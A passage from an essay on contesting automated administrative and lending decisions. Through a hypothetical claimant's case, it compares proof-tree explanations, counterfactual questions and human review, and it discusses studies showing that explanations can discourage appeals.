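This is a good reason for a person to look at the case, but not a strong reason to reverse the refusal, because most of the models give the same result. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a decision is right. If Office B trained 100 models without an input for compensation, all 100 might refuse Ana.

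A decision may be based on incorrect values. For example, a bank's file on an applicant might contain a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the mistake and the model gives a different answer with the correct data, the bank can hardly defend the old decision without questioning the model it relies on.

People can contest a decision by presenting facts it neglected. For example, a student whom a program flags for cheating could produce dated drafts of the essay, which the program never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They defend its use with the principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that basing ideal decisions on more facts does not increase mistakes on average. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but a bank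 that requires a higher probability of repayment can make more mistakes with better evidence.

For example, suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and each of 100 applicants appears to have a 91% chance. It lends to all of them, and nine default. With more information, it would have seen that 80 of them had a 95% chance and the other 20 only 75%. It would have lent to the 80, of whom four would have defaulted, and refused the 20, of whom 15 would have repaid. That makes 19 mistakes instead of nine. The result is still better by the bank's own standards, because a 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, but it is worse for the 15 reliable borrowers who would have been refused.

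The compensation missing from Ana's file counts as a different kind of evidence at each office. Office A's program has a condition for compensation and treats the gap as a "no", so she needs the office to correct that value and rerun the program. Office B's model has no input for compensation, so there it is overruling evidence, and she has to persuade a person that it matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues want operators to show people their own data, let them test other inputs, tell them how far comparable models disagree, and accept new facts from them. They argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all of this. The argument is convincing for showing people their data and accepting new facts, which fit the rights to see one's data and to state a view. It is weaker for disclosing how far comparable models disagree, because the EU court requires operators to explain the procedure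 they actually applied, which did not include those models.

### Letting people ask "what if?"

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is rarely enough to contest a decision, but they think counterfactuals can be useful if the person affected chooses them.

One example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To argue that this was discrimination, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his condition did not affect his work, which his earlier job reports confirmed. Perhaps more work experience would also have got him an interview, but an employer who told him only that would have given him nothing to contest.

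Employers cannot easily provide every counterfactual that might matter. A hiring program might reject a woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Someone therefore has to test combinations of characteristics, and five characteristics with two values each give 31 combinations.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the system a limited number of their own "what if" questions. They accept a limit because someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Office B's model is so small that Ana could reconstruct it with three questions. She already knows the decision for her own data, and she would learn from the answers what the office decides for every other kind of applicant.

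People contesting a decision may not know which questions to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own habits but not which ones are relevant. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help, as a doctor would. This would be expensive, and better-off people might learn how to manipulate the system. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

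Questions are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in a file. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would find the mistake if she happened to ask about that ratio, but showing her the file would be much easier.

Ana's file contains nothing false, so asking a question would help her more. At Office A she could ask what would happen if her savings were compensation for an injury, and learn that the program would grant her claim. At Office B she could not enter the question, which would at least show her that the model ignores the exception. But she would only think to ask if she already knew about the exception.

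### What a proof tree exposes and hides

Office A's proof tree would lead Ana to the right question, because one of its lines is "there is no evidence that her savings are compensation". A complete tree is very good at exposing wrong or missing values because it lists every value the refusal depended on, next to the condition the value met or failed. But it does not show where a value came from, so the office has to add that information.

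Proof trees are much worse at revealing facts that the program neglects, because they have no line for an exception that the programmer forgot.

The principle of total evidence also matters less under a written rule. Any fact that changes the probability of repayment is relevant to a bank, whereas a statute makes most facts irrelevant by design. If Ana had inherited the €12,000 and needed it to repair her roof, an official might sympathise but could not ignore the limit. New facts can overturn a decision under a written rule only if the law makes them relevant, for example through an exception, a vague term or an official's discretion.

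When the rule is written law, the conflict is between interpretations rather than models. If Ana's €12,000 came from her own accident insurance, for example, her claim would depend on whether such a payment counts as compensation for an injury. The tree follows the interpretation the programmer chose and doesn't show the alternative unless the program returns an answer for each interpretation, as the Madrid school-admissions program does for *force majeure*.

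The language models that formalised the AI Act's ban on inferring race from biometric data split evenly over police use. The split shows that the text needs interpreting, but the number of models favouring a reading does not measure how likely that reading is to be wrong. A single court ruling could settle the question. To contest an interpretation, Ana would have to argue from the law's wording and purpose and from past rulings, and the office would have to defend its choice.

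Freiesleben and colleagues mention an earlier tool, Algocate, that generates evidence for and against a decision from norms written in logic. They consider it hard to use in practice because someone has to specify every norm completely and rank the strength of the arguments. This is a serious obstacle for a bank that has never written down its norms. Lawmakers have already written most of the norms for a statutory benefit, and the harder task there is agreeing on what they mean.

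### Are these explanations legal reasons?

Judges and officials give reasons for more than one purpose. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, list four:

1. Reasons improve decisions, because people who have to justify a decision take more care over it.
2. They help the person affected to defend themselves and appeal.
3. They show respect for people as independent agents.
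4. They strengthen the decision maker's authority.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explaining AI systems to ordinary people serves only to support the decision maker's authority. A model's output is no better because somebody will explain it later. Most people cannot use a chart of SHAP values to argue against a decision, though it may give an engineer a clue. An explanation can still make people more willing to accept the decision, and the researchers worry that operators will use explanations to manipulate people.

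The point about care applies to logic programs too, since a program runs whatever rules it is given, good or bad. But people write those rules, and they may take more care if they have to cite a legal provision for each. The point about appeals is much weaker against a proof tree, which gives Ana a rule and a fact that she can dispute. The tree is still not what Wasserman Rozen and colleagues call a justification, which also has to show why the decision is right. To show that, the office must establish that its rules match the law.

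Lawyers' reactions to post-hoc explanations largely fit this argument. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes research in which the explanations were passages of text with the most influential parts marked. Lawyers are used to facts, arguments and evidence, and people who saw these explanations were unsure what to make of them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed several explanation methods, and the researchers could not say that any complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic.

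Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, checked explanation methods against European law on data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of people who manage others' affairs. They found that each area of law needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods fell short mainly in correctness and in indicating how confident the recipient can be in the explanation. Both gaps matter in an appeal because someone who relies on a false explanation may challenge the wrong part of the decision.

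*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls legal rights to explanation "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning differ deeply. This claim is too sweeping for a program like Office A's, whose steps follow the conditions of the legal rule.

### Explanations can discourage appeals

Explanations may also influence whether people appeal. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

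On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. Explanations also raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers found that this was mostly because people felt the court respected them.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. In this invented example, an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone with a good case who appeals wins:

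| | Appeals by people correctly refused | Appeals by people wrongly refused | All appeals | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 300 | 70 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 108 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 168 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but the reassuring one leaves more mistakes uncorrected. People with no case save time and money by not appealing, and the office can deal with the other appeals sooner. But if Ana gives up, she loses money she is entitled to, and the office is less likely to discover the fault in its form.

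The Dublin averages combine people who had a good case with people who did not, and people may act differently after a real ruling than after an imagined one. The role of respect is concerning because an explanation can seem respectful without containing anything useful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification.

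Neither the study nor Winikoff's experiment with robots shows whether explanations help people recognise a bad decision. A more useful experiment would include both right and wrong decisions and measure whether explanations make people more likely to appeal against the wrong ones.

### What a human reviewer must add

An explanation is of little use if the person has nowhere to take a complaint. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Contributors disagreed about what contestability is but generally expected the same appeal processes as for human decisions. Lyons and colleagues argue that contestability requires an explanation, a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing the decision. They cite a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their content. Of the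 230 who had appealed, many had trouble, for example because the platform gave no instructions or never replied.

A reviewer who only runs the system again will repeat its mistake, because Office B's model will give Ana a score of 0.9 every time. The reviewer must accept evidence that the system has no input for, such as a letter from Ana's insurer, and have the authority to replace the result. If the dispute is about the law, the reviewer must also be free to reject the programmer's interpretation. Reviewers should give their own written reasons, because having to justify a refusal may make them examine it more carefully.

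The reviewer should also help look for the mistake. Huang and Grote observe that otherwise the person affected by an individual decision has to detect the errors in it. At Office A, a reviewer could read the line about missing evidence and ask Ana where her savings came from, even if her complaint said only that the refusal seemed unfair.

If Ana wins, the office will correct only her file, and its form will still not ask other applicants where their savings came from. The reviewer therefore needs a way to have the form changed and earlier refusals reopened. If Office A has kept its proof trees, it can search them for every refusal that depended on the same line about compensation and ask those applicants the missing question. Office B would have to contact everyone it has refused.
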